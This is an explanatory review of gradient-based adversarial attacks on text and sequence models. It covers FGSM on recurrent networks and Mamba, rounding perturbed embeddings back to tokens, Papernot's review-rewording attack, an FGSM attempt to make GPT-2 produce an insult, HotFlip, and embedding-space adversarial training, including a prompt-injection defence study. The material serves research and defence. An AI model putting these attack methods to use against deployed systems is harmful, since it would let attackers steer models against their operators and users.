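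Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, found vanishing gradients when they tried FGSM on networks that recognize a speaker's sex, emotion or identity from six seconds of raw audio. Each recording had 96,000 numbers, which the network grouped into 150 steps for its LSTM layer. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 numbers. Their mathematical explanation bounds each factor by the slope of tanh but leaves out the recurrent weights, so it would imply that gradients vanish in every such network. The condition from Pascanu and colleagues is better because it includes those weights.

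To get around the vanishing gradient, Gong and Poellabauer replaced the recurrent layer with convolutional layers, calculated the perturbation on this substitute model and applied it to the original. With two sign steps and ε = 0.015, the recurrent network's error rate in telling sad from angry speech rose from 16% to 48%, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't report the result of attacking the recurrent network directly, so it isn't clear how much the vanishing gradient would have weakened the attack.

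### What a tiny gradient means

Gong and Poellabauer wrote that the early gradients were not calculated effectively, but backpropagation may have calculated them correctly. A derivative near zero means that a *small* change to that input would hardly affect the output. It gives little information about the effect of a large change, such as replacing a word.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, have data on both situations. They generated sequences of 100 steps of random noise, added a signal at known steps and trained LSTMs to sort the sequences into two classes. Then they compared the sizes of the input gradients with the true location of the signal, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. With the signal in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time and the overlap was 0.000. It had barely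 learned to use the signal, so small gradients there were accurate. With the signal between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, and yet the overlap was still 0.000. The network plainly used those steps, but its gradients hardly showed it. (The score compares sizes as well as positions, so gradients that are small everywhere could also lower it.)

An attacker who relies on the gradient could therefore miss an important word. The risk is greatest when the loss depends only on the end of the sequence, as in a sentiment classifier that uses only the last state. Computing a loss at every position gives each token at least one short path to the loss. Averaging the states of all steps before the final layer, as Papernot and colleagues' film-review classifier did, has the same effect.

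### Equal steps for unequal tokens

FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so it moves a token with almost no influence as far as a decisive one. If the small model reads 21 words and only its last output counts, the first word has a millionth of the last word's effect on the last state, yet FGSM moves both equally far. A Euclidean step moves the last word by 87% of the step's length and the first by less than a millionth of it.

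With "good the fine" and equal weights, the difference is smaller. A Euclidean step moves "fine" a third as far as "the", because the gradient for "fine" is a third as large.

In an image attack, the budget limits each pixel separately, so changing unimportant pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Text attacks usually try to change as few tokens as possible, so a full step on a token that barely matters can waste an edit. An attacker can keep the sign step but apply it only at the positions with the largest gradients.

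Very small gradients can also round to zero. In the small model, this happens after roughly 150 steps in the usual 32-bit format. Because sign(0) is 0, FGSM then leaves the token unchanged, while a token slightly fewer steps away still gets the full perturbation. Whether FGSM changes a distant token can therefore depend on the number format.

### Transformers and other long-range models

In a transformer, each position uses information from other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. The gradient from an output to a token 500 places back passes through the same number of layers as the gradient to an adjacent token, so distance alone doesn't shrink it. It can still be small if the attention weights on that token are small. The formula for the error at the logits is the same as before. In a language model, each position can use information only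 from itself and earlier positions, so the gradient at token s is still a sum over the outputs from s onwards.

Ismail and colleagues gave their LSTM a similar shortcut by letting each step attend to all inputs so far. The overlap between gradient and signal rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for early, middle and late signals, and accuracy was 100% in all three cases. The overlap is still low, but it is no longer higher for signals near the end of the sequence.

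Exponential decay also occurs in state space models such as Mamba, which carry a running state like a recurrent network but train faster. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that the derivative of such a layer's output with respect to an earlier input decays exponentially with the distance between them. The proof covers models that multiply each entry of the old state by a number strictly between 0 and 1, as Mamba does.

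Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on small photographs presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to a few of the pixels. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to guessing among ten classes, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer was more sensitive at the start, falling from 58.0% to 44.7% with noise on the first 32 pixels and to 53.5% with noise on the last 32. They call this an adversarial attack, although the noise isn't computed from the gradient. Pixel sequences may not behave like text, but the gap for Mamba is so wide that an attacker should probably start near the end of the input.

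### Where the gradient stops

The calculations so far assume that the model doesn't choose a token anywhere between the input and the loss. A decoder that writes freely chooses one at every step and reads it back as input. The chosen token stays the same under small changes in the state, until the state crosses a threshold and the token switches. In the small model, the FGSM step lowered the first state from 0.9 to 0.75, but A remained the more probable symbol, so a model reading its own outputs would have received the same A as before. The derivative through the choice is therefore zero, except at a state of exactly 0, where the choice switches to B and no derivative exists. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with the sign function in FGSM, whose derivative is "zero or undefined everywhere". Sampling doesn't help, because once the random number has been drawn, the sampled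 token responds to changes in the state in the same way.

Teacher forcing feeds the decoder the reference tokens instead of the tokens it would choose, so the gradient can pass through the states or the attention layers. However, the loss does not measure how the decoder would continue after a changed token.

For the first step, the gradient with teacher forcing can equal the gradient of the same loss when the decoder is fed its own output. This happens if the labels are the model's own most probable output, because teacher forcing then supplies the same tokens that the decoder would have chosen, and a sufficiently small perturbation wouldn't change them. The two gradients differ once a step is large enough to change a token.

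An alternative is to give the decoder an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the output probabilities. This is differentiable, but the decoder then receives vectors that don't correspond to any token, and it may behave differently on them than on text.

### Choosing input steps with the Jacobian

The gradient of the loss adds up the effects on all outputs. For an attacker who wants to change some outputs and keep the rest, it's more useful to see the effects separately. The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with an entry ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of an input i and an output j. For the small model, the sensitivities of A's logit to the first coordinate of each word are:

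| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| fine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To change only the second output, the attacker would choose "the", which affects that output twice as strongly as "good" does and doesn't affect the first. A sign step on "the" alone produces A B A once ε exceeds 0.3. The ordinary FGSM step needs only 0.2, but it moves all three words, including "fine", which can't affect the second output.

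Papernot and colleagues proposed this method for networks that output sequences. The attacker picks a desired output y* and looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within a chosen distance of y*. The size of the change can be measured by the number of altered steps. For each output step j that has to change, the attacker selects inputs xᵢ that affect that step strongly and the others weakly, then moves them in the direction sign(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) × sign(y*ⱼ). This direction can be wrong. If the output is 0.5 and the target is 0.2, the output needs to fall, but the target is positive, so the formula raises it. Replacing sign(y*ⱼ) with sign(y*ⱼ − yⱼ) would correct this.

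They tested the method on a plain recurrent network trained on 100 pairs of synthetic numerical sequences. Each sequence had ten steps, with five values per input step and three per output step. They drew the values at random, then altered them so that each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. The training loss was squared error, the usual choice when outputs are numbers instead of tokens.

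The published result is a single worked example. The attack aimed to change one value at output step 5 and another at output step 8, and it succeeded with important changes to only two input values, at steps 4 and 6. These are one and two steps before the outputs they changed, which fits the dependencies built into the data. The paper leaves a detailed quantitative evaluation to future work, so the example shows that the method can work but not how often. The inputs could also take any real value, which makes the task much easier than changing words.

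The Jacobian also takes more computation. The gradient of a loss takes one backward pass, while the full Jacobian takes one for every output value, or 30 in this experiment. A translation of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has 600,000 logits, so an attacker would have to compute the Jacobian for only a few of them.

In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) later measured gradient attacks on LSTMs with sequence outputs. They point out that without class labels there is no accepted standard for when such an attack has succeeded, so they used each model's ordinary performance measure. Their FGSM-based baseline, which appears to follow the raw gradient rather than its sign, altered one word per input and raised a language model's perplexity from 150 to 240. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so the loss rose from about 5.01 to 5.48. Replacing a word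 at random raised the perplexity nearly as much, to 230.

The gradient had a much larger advantage over random noise on speech, where the attack can add the perturbation directly to the input. Against a speech recogniser, 90% of FGSM-based attacks worsened the transcription, compared with 41% for random noise. On a spelling corrector, which reads text, the figures were 74% and 65%. The samples were small, with 20 recordings and 160 sentences, and the models differed in more than their inputs. But this pattern would be expected if much of the gradient's advantage disappears when a perturbed vector has to be converted back into a real word or character.

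## Turning perturbed word vectors back into text

An FGSM step on text produces a list of vectors, but users can normally send a model only text, so the attacker has to turn the vectors back into tokens. The simplest way is rounding, which replaces each perturbed embedding with the nearest token embedding. Usually the nearest one is the original, so the text doesn't change.

In the small model, the sign step with ε = 0.1 raised the loss on "good the fine" from 0.205 to 0.297 and moved the three embeddings to (0.9, 0.3), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.3). Each of these points is 0.14 from its original word and at least 0.58 from any other. Rounding each point to the nearest word therefore restores the original text, and the loss returns to 0.205.

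### Passing the midpoint

Let v be the vector from a token's embedding to a neighbour's embedding. A perturbation η takes the token past the midpoint between the two only if

η·v > ‖v‖²/2

The part of the step that points towards the neighbour must therefore be longer than half the distance from the original word to the neighbour. For a sign step η = εs, where s is the list of signs, this requires a budget of ε > ‖v‖²/(2s·v). If s·v is zero or negative, the step doesn't move towards the neighbour, and no budget is large enough.

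In the small model, s is (−1, 1) for every word. "Fine" turns into "the" once ε exceeds 0.26, "the" turns into "dull" above 0.29, and "good" turns into "the" above 0.65. "Good" can never turn into "fine", although "fine" is its closest neighbour, because the step moves it away from "fine".

| ε | Loss on the vectors | Text after rounding | Loss on the text | Output on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
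| 0.1 | 0.297 | good the fine | 0.205 | A A A |
| 0.25 | 0.501 | good the fine | 0.205 | A A A |
| 0.28 | 0.553 | good the the | 0.329 | A A A |
| 0.3 | 0.589 | good dull the | 0.746 | A B B |

The attack changes the output for the vectors as soon as ε exceeds 0.2, but needs 0.29 to change it for the text. At 0.3, the text has a higher loss than the vectors because rounding moves "the" to "dull", a distance of 0.76, while the step itself covered only 0.42. So rounding can also help an attacker, but the first-order estimate no longer predicts the result well. The edit is also no longer small, since a reader might well think that a text containing "dull" deserves a B.

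### Long steps that reach no word

Rounding is harder with real embeddings than in this two-dimensional example. The example has only four words, and the gradient at "the" happens to point almost exactly at "dull". Real word embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and most directions from a word don't point toward any other word.

With embeddings of 128 numbers and ε = 0.1, the sign step has length 0.1 × √128, or about 1.13. If a neighbouring word is 1 away, the step is longer than the distance to it. But to end up closer to that word than to the original, the vector must pass the midpoint by moving more than 0.5 towards the neighbour, which requires a cosine above 0.44 between the step and the direction to that word. Unrelated directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in size, so the step moves the vector only about 0.1, the same as ε, towards the neighbour or away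 from it. More dimensions don't help, because they lengthen the step and shrink the typical cosine by the same factor.

Even if 10,000 words lay at distance 1 in random directions, the step would have less than a 1% chance of passing the midpoint to any of them. Gradients are not random with respect to words. In a sentiment classifier, they probably tend to point towards words of the opposite sentiment, which improves the odds. But the attacker still needs a suitable word nearby, and the gradient does not guarantee one.

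An embedding's Voronoi region is the set of points nearer to it than to any other embedding. An FGSM step that stays within one region changes the model's computation but not the text recovered from the vector. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a language model's internal states into regions in the same way, and a state close to a border is a near tie between two tokens.

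Some robustness research deliberately stays inside these regions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that certain attention patterns in small transformers can't change under any perturbation within a budget. For one of these models, BERT-tiny, they used budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, which they put at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. The original text is the only text within such a budget, so the proofs describe how the network behaves around an input but don't cover replacing even one word.

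Rounding to the nearest tokens can also undo a long optimisation. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the loss typically returned to its starting level when its optimised vectors were rounded, because the nearest tokens were often farther away than the error the attack could tolerate.

### The film-review attack

Papernot and colleagues avoided rounding by considering only real words from the start. Besides the synthetic number sequences, they attacked an LSTM that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack runs as follows:

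1. Store the class y that the model gives to the review x.
2. Make a working copy x* of the review.
3. Repeat the next three steps for as long as the model still gives x* the class y.
4. Select a word i in x*.
5. Search the dictionary for the word z for which the signs of x*[i] − z best match the signs of the Jacobian for word i and class y.
6. Put z in the place of word i.

When the loop ends, x* is the adversarial review. The Jacobian in step 5 contains the derivatives of the score for y with respect to the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. Where a derivative is positive, a smaller number lowers the score, so the attacker wants x*[i] − z to be positive too. A word that matched all 128 signs would, to first order, lower the score through every coordinate, but the dictionary is unlikely to contain one. If signs agreed only by chance, the best of 10,000 words would match about 85 of them.

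The rule has no ε and doesn't limit how far the new word may be from the old one. It also uses only signs, not sizes. In the small model, the signs of the derivatives of A's score are (+, −). As replacements for "fine", both "the" and "dull" match these signs, so the rule ranks them equally, even though "dull" lowers the state by 1.65 and "the" by only 0.8. The published algorithm also doesn't specify how to select the word in step 4, and as printed it uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, even after several words have changed.

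Later papers often cite this attack as FGSM for text, but it differentiates a class score, whereas FGSM differentiates the loss. With two classes, the gradient of the loss on y is

∇L = −(1 − p)∇(z_y − z_other)

where p is the probability of y and the two z are the logits. Raising the loss means narrowing the gap between the two logits. Lowering z_y alone usually does that, and in the small model it always does, because the logits are h and −h. In general, though, a new word could lower z_y and lower the other logit even more, which would make the model more confident in y. Papernot and colleagues chose the logits because their gradients are numerically more stable, and wrote that the results are the same.

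The attack changed the model's classification of all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. The attack keeps replacing words until the classification changes, so the number of replacements is more informative than the 100% success rate, but the paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen words. The LSTM was also overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training reviews and 78.21% on test reviews, and the paper reports the attack only on the training reviews.

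Papernot and colleagues give an example that turns "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A reader would still take this as a negative review, so the model's classification is wrong, but the sentence isn't ordinary English. They didn't check whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, and left grammar and meaning to future work.

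### FGSM followed by a search for the nearest words

Other researchers applied FGSM more literally. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) reports using it on a short description of a motorcycle, which a classifier had correctly labeled "Means of Transportation". FGSM changed the label to "Company" but made the text unreadable. Altering only the characters with the largest gradients also left the text unnatural.

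Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, expected whole words to work better because similar words have similar embeddings, so a replacement might make sense. They used GloVe, a public collection of 300-dimensional embeddings for about 2.2 million words. They perturbed the embedding of every word in a text and rounded each result to the nearest word. Searching such a large vocabulary for the nearest word took most of the computing time, so they used an approximate method.

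They tested three convolutional classifiers, one for the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and two for the topics of Reuters news stories, with two and five topics. Conveniently for the question of rounding, they measured accuracy both on the perturbed vectors and on the final text:

| Input | IMDB | Two topics | Five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 87.87% | 98.54% | 87.01% |
| Perturbed vectors, every ε from 0.25 to 0.40 | 12.13% | 1.46% | 11.28% |
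| Rounded text, ε = 0.25 | 67.70% | 96.80% | 84.62% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.30 | 40.74% | 91.10% | 79.49% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.35 | 19.90% | 79.28% | 71.62% |
| Rounded text, ε = 0.40 | 13.34% | 64.95% | 58.80% |

The attack worked almost as well as possible on the vectors. The 12.13% accuracy on film reviews and the 1.46% are each exactly 100% minus the clean accuracy, as they would be if the step had reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones. This suggests that the loss used the model's own predictions as labels. Rounding then undid nearly all of the damage to the two-topic classifier at ε = 0.25 and about two thirds of it at 0.40.

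The film reviews degraded much more. Gong and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that sentiment words often have neighbours with the opposite meaning, whereas the neighbours of a financial term tend to be other financial terms.

A step proportional to the gradient itself, at its largest setting, left the two-topic classifier with 63.49% accuracy on the vectors and 65.23% on the text, so rounding restored less than two points of accuracy. The sign step left almost the same accuracy on the text, but only 1.46% on the vectors. The geometry would lead one to expect this, because the sign step moves every word equally far and rounding erases most of those movements.

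Most words round back to themselves. In the three FGSM examples that Gong and colleagues printed, between 9% and 20% of the words changed. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) is therefore wrong that the method replaces all words with their neighbours, but its complaint that the method produces word salad is fair. One review's "still gives you an eerie feeling" became "not gives you considered unnerving feeling".

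Their other gradient attacks changed fewer words, but the results were odd in other ways. In one review, "cliché" became "TahitiNut", a word probably found only in a vocabulary of millions. In another, the closing "4/10" became "7/10". That edit is small and fluent, but it changes the reviewer's rating, so the correct label may have changed too.

Gong and colleagues measured the quality of their texts with the word mover's distance, the least total distance that the words of one text must move in embedding space to match the words of the other. They give examples but no human ratings to show that the distance tracks quality. Because it is calculated from embeddings, it tends to give a good score to any replacement that rounding selects, including "bad" for "good" if the two are neighbours. FGSM with a nearest-word search nevertheless became a baseline for later attacks, as in *TextBugger*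 (2018).

### Textbook FGSM on GPT-2

The 2020 blog post *Adversarial NLP examples with Fast Gradient Sign Method* describes an attempt to make GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, answer a friendly greeting with a two-word insult. The attack took a targeted sign step, using a mask to select the output positions that counted. It then rounded each vector to the token with the smallest cosine distance.

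The text changed usefully only when the step was large. The post gives altered inputs for ε = 0.7 and ε = 0.8, and the best result was a reply that its author jokingly read as a polite form of the insult. This was a single trial, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The budgets also can't be compared directly with those of Gong and colleagues, because different models use embeddings of different sizes.

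Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. When ε is large, the perturbation outweighs the original embedding, so the direction of the sum depends mostly on the signs of the gradient. Different tokens whose gradients have the same signs will then tend to round to the same replacement, which defeats the purpose of starting from a given text.

The post also points out that rounding returns one token for each vector, so a five-token prompt stays at five tokens whatever the value of ε. The attacker can't insert a "not", delete a word or replace one token with two. Image attacks don't have this problem because a picture keeps the same number of pixels.

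A trained decoder can replace the nearest-word search. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024), an encoder turns the text into a vector, FGSM perturbs that vector, and a decoder turns the result into tokens. The decoder has learned to produce text, so it should do better than matching each word's vector to its nearest word separately, but it may fail to reproduce the parts of the text that the attacker wanted to keep. Barham and Feizi had already warned in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) that such encoder-decoder pairs reconstruct long texts poorly, and IMDB reviews can exceed 2,000 words.

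### Training on perturbed embeddings

Perturbed vectors only need to be rounded to real words if somebody has to send the result as text. A developer training a model can feed it the perturbed vectors directly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this with LSTM classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and their method is probably the most successful use of FGSM's idea on text.

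They joined the embeddings of a whole review into one long vector s and computed

r = −εg/‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The minus sign appears because g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label y, and the loss is minus that log-probability. So r is the Euclidean step from the derivation of FGSM, and ε limits the length of the whole perturbation. Training minimises the sum of two losses, the ordinary loss on s and the loss on s + r with the same label. It recalculates r at every training step but treats it as a constant when updating the weights.

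To first order, the second loss is L(s) + ε‖∇L‖. The extra term penalises a steep loss, so the model learns to make its predictions less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. One can also add such a penalty directly. The overview *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the squared length of the gradient at the embeddings as one option, and notes that such penalties usually need less computation than adversarial training but may protect less well against targeted attacks.

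A model could make a perturbation of fixed length nearly irrelevant simply by learning very large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings. They subtracted the mean embedding from each one and divided the result by the standard deviation, weighting both the mean and the standard deviation by how often each word occurs in the training data.

The perturbations were small. On IMDB, where ε = 5 worked very well, the average review had 239 words. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over that many words moves each one by about 0.32, while a typical normalised embedding, which had 256 numbers, has a length of about 16. Hardly any of the perturbed embeddings would be closer to a different word than to the original.

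A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels, so it could also use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in IMDB. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after. Without a perturbation, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The method therefore computes the gradient at a point a tiny random step away from s.

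The error rates on the IMDB test reviews were:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial methods | 6.09% |

Normalising the embeddings does not explain the improvement, since ordinary training without normalisation gave an error rate of 7.33%. The best earlier model in the comparison had an error rate of 5.94% and used a more complicated architecture that read each review in both directions.

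The two rows with random noise test whether the direction of the perturbation matters. With labelled reviews only, noise lowered the error by 0.19 points and adversarial training by 1.18. Miyato and colleagues explain that random noise in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For an average review, s has about 61,000 numbers, and a random perturbation typically has about 0.4% of the first-order effect of an adversarial one of the same length. With the unlabelled reviews, noise did better, achieving about 40% of the gain from virtual adversarial training. So the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the benefit.

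The gains on other datasets were mostly smaller. Adversarial training lowered the error from 6.24% to 5.61% on Amazon reviews of electronics, and from 17.9% to 16.8% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets. Virtual adversarial training alone raised the Rotten Tomatoes error to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on the many unlabelled texts had outweighed the loss on the few labelled ones.

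Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the network had first learned to predict words and both adjectives occur in the same places. After adversarial training, "bad" was the 19th-nearest. With ordinary embeddings, an attacker who rounds a perturbed "good" to a nearby word therefore has a fair chance of reversing the meaning of the sentence.

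Goodfellow and colleagues had presented adversarial training on images both as a defence and as regularisation, which helps a model do better on new data. Miyato and colleagues proposed it for text only as regularisation, reasoning that a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and that an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer.

Barham and Feizi wanted perturbations that a person could read, so that developers could see which word the attack was pushing where. An earlier method had limited each word's perturbation to combinations of the directions to its nearest neighbours. They went further and allowed only one neighbour. If r is the perturbation of a word and u is the direction, of length 1, to the neighbour that r points towards most closely, they replaced r with (r·u)u. They also kept the perturbation only for the words where it was largest and set the rest to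 zero. (Their pseudocode scales each word's gradient to the same length before this selection, which would leave nothing to select by after a single step. Scaling the gradient of the whole text at once, as Miyato and colleagues did, avoids this.)

They then measured the perplexity of the altered reviews under a language model trained on the same reviews, where lower perplexity means more probable text. The originals had a perplexity of 117.93. Miyato's method raised it to 122.53, the earlier neighbour-based method to 123.86, and theirs to only 119.02, with little or no loss of accuracy in the trained classifier. However, moving a word's vector towards a neighbour does not by itself replace the word, because the vector still rounds back to the original unless it passes the midpoint between them.

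### Embedding-space training since 2025

Developers still train language models on perturbed embeddings, many of them more to improve accuracy than to defend against attacks. *RanAT4BIE* (2025) notes that adversarial training had made image models more robust but worse on ordinary inputs, while in language tasks it could improve both. It adds that language research has mostly turned to improving performance on ordinary inputs.

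*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) uses the FGSM step itself, ε·sign(g), to fine-tune language models, with ε = 0.0001. Even allowing for different embedding sizes, this is far smaller than the 0.7 used in the GPT-2 trial. The small step is not a drawback in training, because the perturbed vectors don't have to be turned back into words.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on six tasks ranging from emotion detection to summarisation. Training on perturbed embeddings raised the average score in all six training arrangements, by between 0.24 and 3.35 points. When the model learned the tasks one after another with no other aid, the score rose from 55.21 to 55.90. Each task had only 200 test examples, so a difference of that size could easily be chance, although it's encouraging that the score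 rose in all six arrangements.

Random noise looks better in newer work than it did in 2016. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites an earlier result for NEFTune, a method that adds random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning. It raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 29.79% to 64.69%. This doesn't contradict the noise control of Miyato and colleagues, who compared the classification errors from noise and adversarial perturbations, because the NEFTune figures compare noise only with no noise. But the figures show that a model can benefit a great deal from perturbed embeddings even when the perturbations aren't computed from a gradient.

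Some researchers have also returned to the claim, which Miyato and colleagues gave up, that such training protects a model against altered text. The approach appeals to them in large part because it needs less computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that searching for real tokens at every training step often takes too much computation for large models, and that perturbing embeddings takes much less.

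Some theory supports training on perturbed word vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, an upper bound on the error under altered inputs that falls as the training perturbations grow. The bound also depends on the embedding matrix, which should stretch vectors neither too much nor too little. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, and it's uncertain how much of the proof applies to a full language model.

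*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared several kinds of training for models that rank search results or rate answers. Stronger training on swapped words consistently made the models more robust to word swaps. Neither this nor training on perturbed embeddings reliably helped when the attacker inserted new content, and for some models stronger training made them more vulnerable. Perturbing existing embeddings can't represent inserted text because the number of tokens stays fixed. Training on inserted content worked best against insertions but carried over less well to swaps.

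Adding some attacks made of real tokens to the perturbed embeddings may be the sensible compromise. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes a 2025 method, MixAT, that did this and got better results in a similar running time.

*SecPO* (2026) made the most direct comparison. It aimed to train Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after training with perturbed embeddings in six set-ups, and 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of attack texts. The trials covered only one model and one training method, and the gap at the lower end is small. Still, none of the six did better than plain text, and the rest of the experiments used text attacks, partly because real attackers supply text and not vectors. Miyato and colleagues gave much the same reason ten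 years earlier for not calling their method a defence.

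## Choosing replacement tokens from the gradient

FGSM searches a box around the input for the change η that most increases the linear estimate g·η. An attacker who needs real tokens can keep the estimate and replace the box with a finite list of changes, the jumps from the current token to every other token in the vocabulary. Swapping a token with embedding e_old for one with embedding e_new changes the input by e_new − e_old, so the predicted change in loss is

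(e_new − e_old)·g

where g is the gradient at that position. An untargeted attack takes the swap with the highest score.

One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table scores every single-token swap. A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 599,980 such swaps, and measuring their true losses would take a forward pass for each.

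The film-review attack of Papernot and colleagues uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, while this score also uses their sizes. Neither limits the length of a step. Long steps tend to score higher, because the score grows in proportion to the distance moved in a given direction. Its error typically grows with the square of that distance, so the swaps with the highest scores tend to be those whose effects are poorly estimated.

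### Replacing each word by "dull"

In the small model, "good the fine" has a loss of 0.205 when the label is A at every position. Suppose that the attacker may replace one word by "dull". The score of each swap is then the change in the word's contribution to the state, multiplied by the state gradient:

| Swap | Change in contribution | State gradient | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise | New output |
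|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good → dull | −1.75 | −0.210 | 0.367 | 0.909 | B B A |
| the → dull | −0.85 | −0.231 | 0.196 | 0.324 | A B A |
| fine → dull | −1.65 | −0.076 | 0.125 | 0.460 | A A B |

The estimate correctly puts "good" first, but it ranks "the" above "fine", although replacing "fine" raises the loss more. After "fine", the model gives A a probability of 0.886, so the loss is nearly flat and the gradient is small. The swap moves the state from 1.025 to −0.625, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to A's logit grows in size from 0.114 to 0.777 along the way, but the estimate uses only the slope at the start.

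The best position to replace also depends on the weights in the sequence loss. With weights of (0, 0, 1), the predicted rises are 0.100, 0.097 and 0.376, so the best word to replace is the third instead of the first. The actual rises are 0.148, 0.142 and 1.381. They are in the same order as the predictions, but the estimate for "fine" is less than a third of the actual rise.

### HotFlip

The best-known attack built on this estimate is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, designed mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It represents each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Changing an a to a b adds −1 at the entry for a and +1 at the entry for b. The estimated change in loss is therefore

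∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the two entries. This is the same score as before. The model obtains an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so the chain rule gives ∂J/∂x_b = e_b·g.

Rounding can't change the number of tokens, but HotFlip can insert and delete characters by treating each edit as a series of flips within a word. Deleting the "t" of "talk" shifts the other letters left, which takes four flips (t to a, a to l, l to k, and k to padding). Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" takes two flips, because "t" becomes "!" and the padding after it becomes "t". HotFlip adds up the estimated increases in loss from the flips and divides the sum by √(2N), the length of a change made of N flips. Without this division, edits near the start of a long word could score highest merely because they move more characters. The resulting score estimates the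 rise in loss per unit of distance rather than the total rise.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. At each step, it extends each of the b best partly edited texts by one edit and keeps the b best results. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up their estimated changes in loss, each calculated from the gradient of the text just before that edit. With r edits, the search takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and 20 edits, that is 200 of each. A beam search that measured the true loss of every possible flip would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

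Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, a set of news stories divided equally into four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology), with 120,000 stories for training and 7,600 for testing. The classifier combined a convolutional network over characters with a two-layer LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, and each changed word had to be absent from the vocabulary, so that an edit wouldn't turn one real word into another.

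On a tenth of the test stories, beam search with a beam of 10 fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong class. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Greedy search, which keeps only one text, did worse, especially at high confidence. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from World at 57% to Science/Technology at 95%. (The classifier was hardly sure of its first answer.)

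The changes reduced people's accuracy much less. In a test with 600 stories, half of them altered, crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

HotFlip is also cheap enough to use in training. For this purpose, Ebrahimi and colleagues took only one backward pass per story and flipped the highest-scoring 20% of characters all at once. They compared this with Miyato and colleagues' perturbed embeddings, adapted to characters, and with random character changes. The attack in the last column uses beam search and flips only:

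| Training method | Error on clean stories | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

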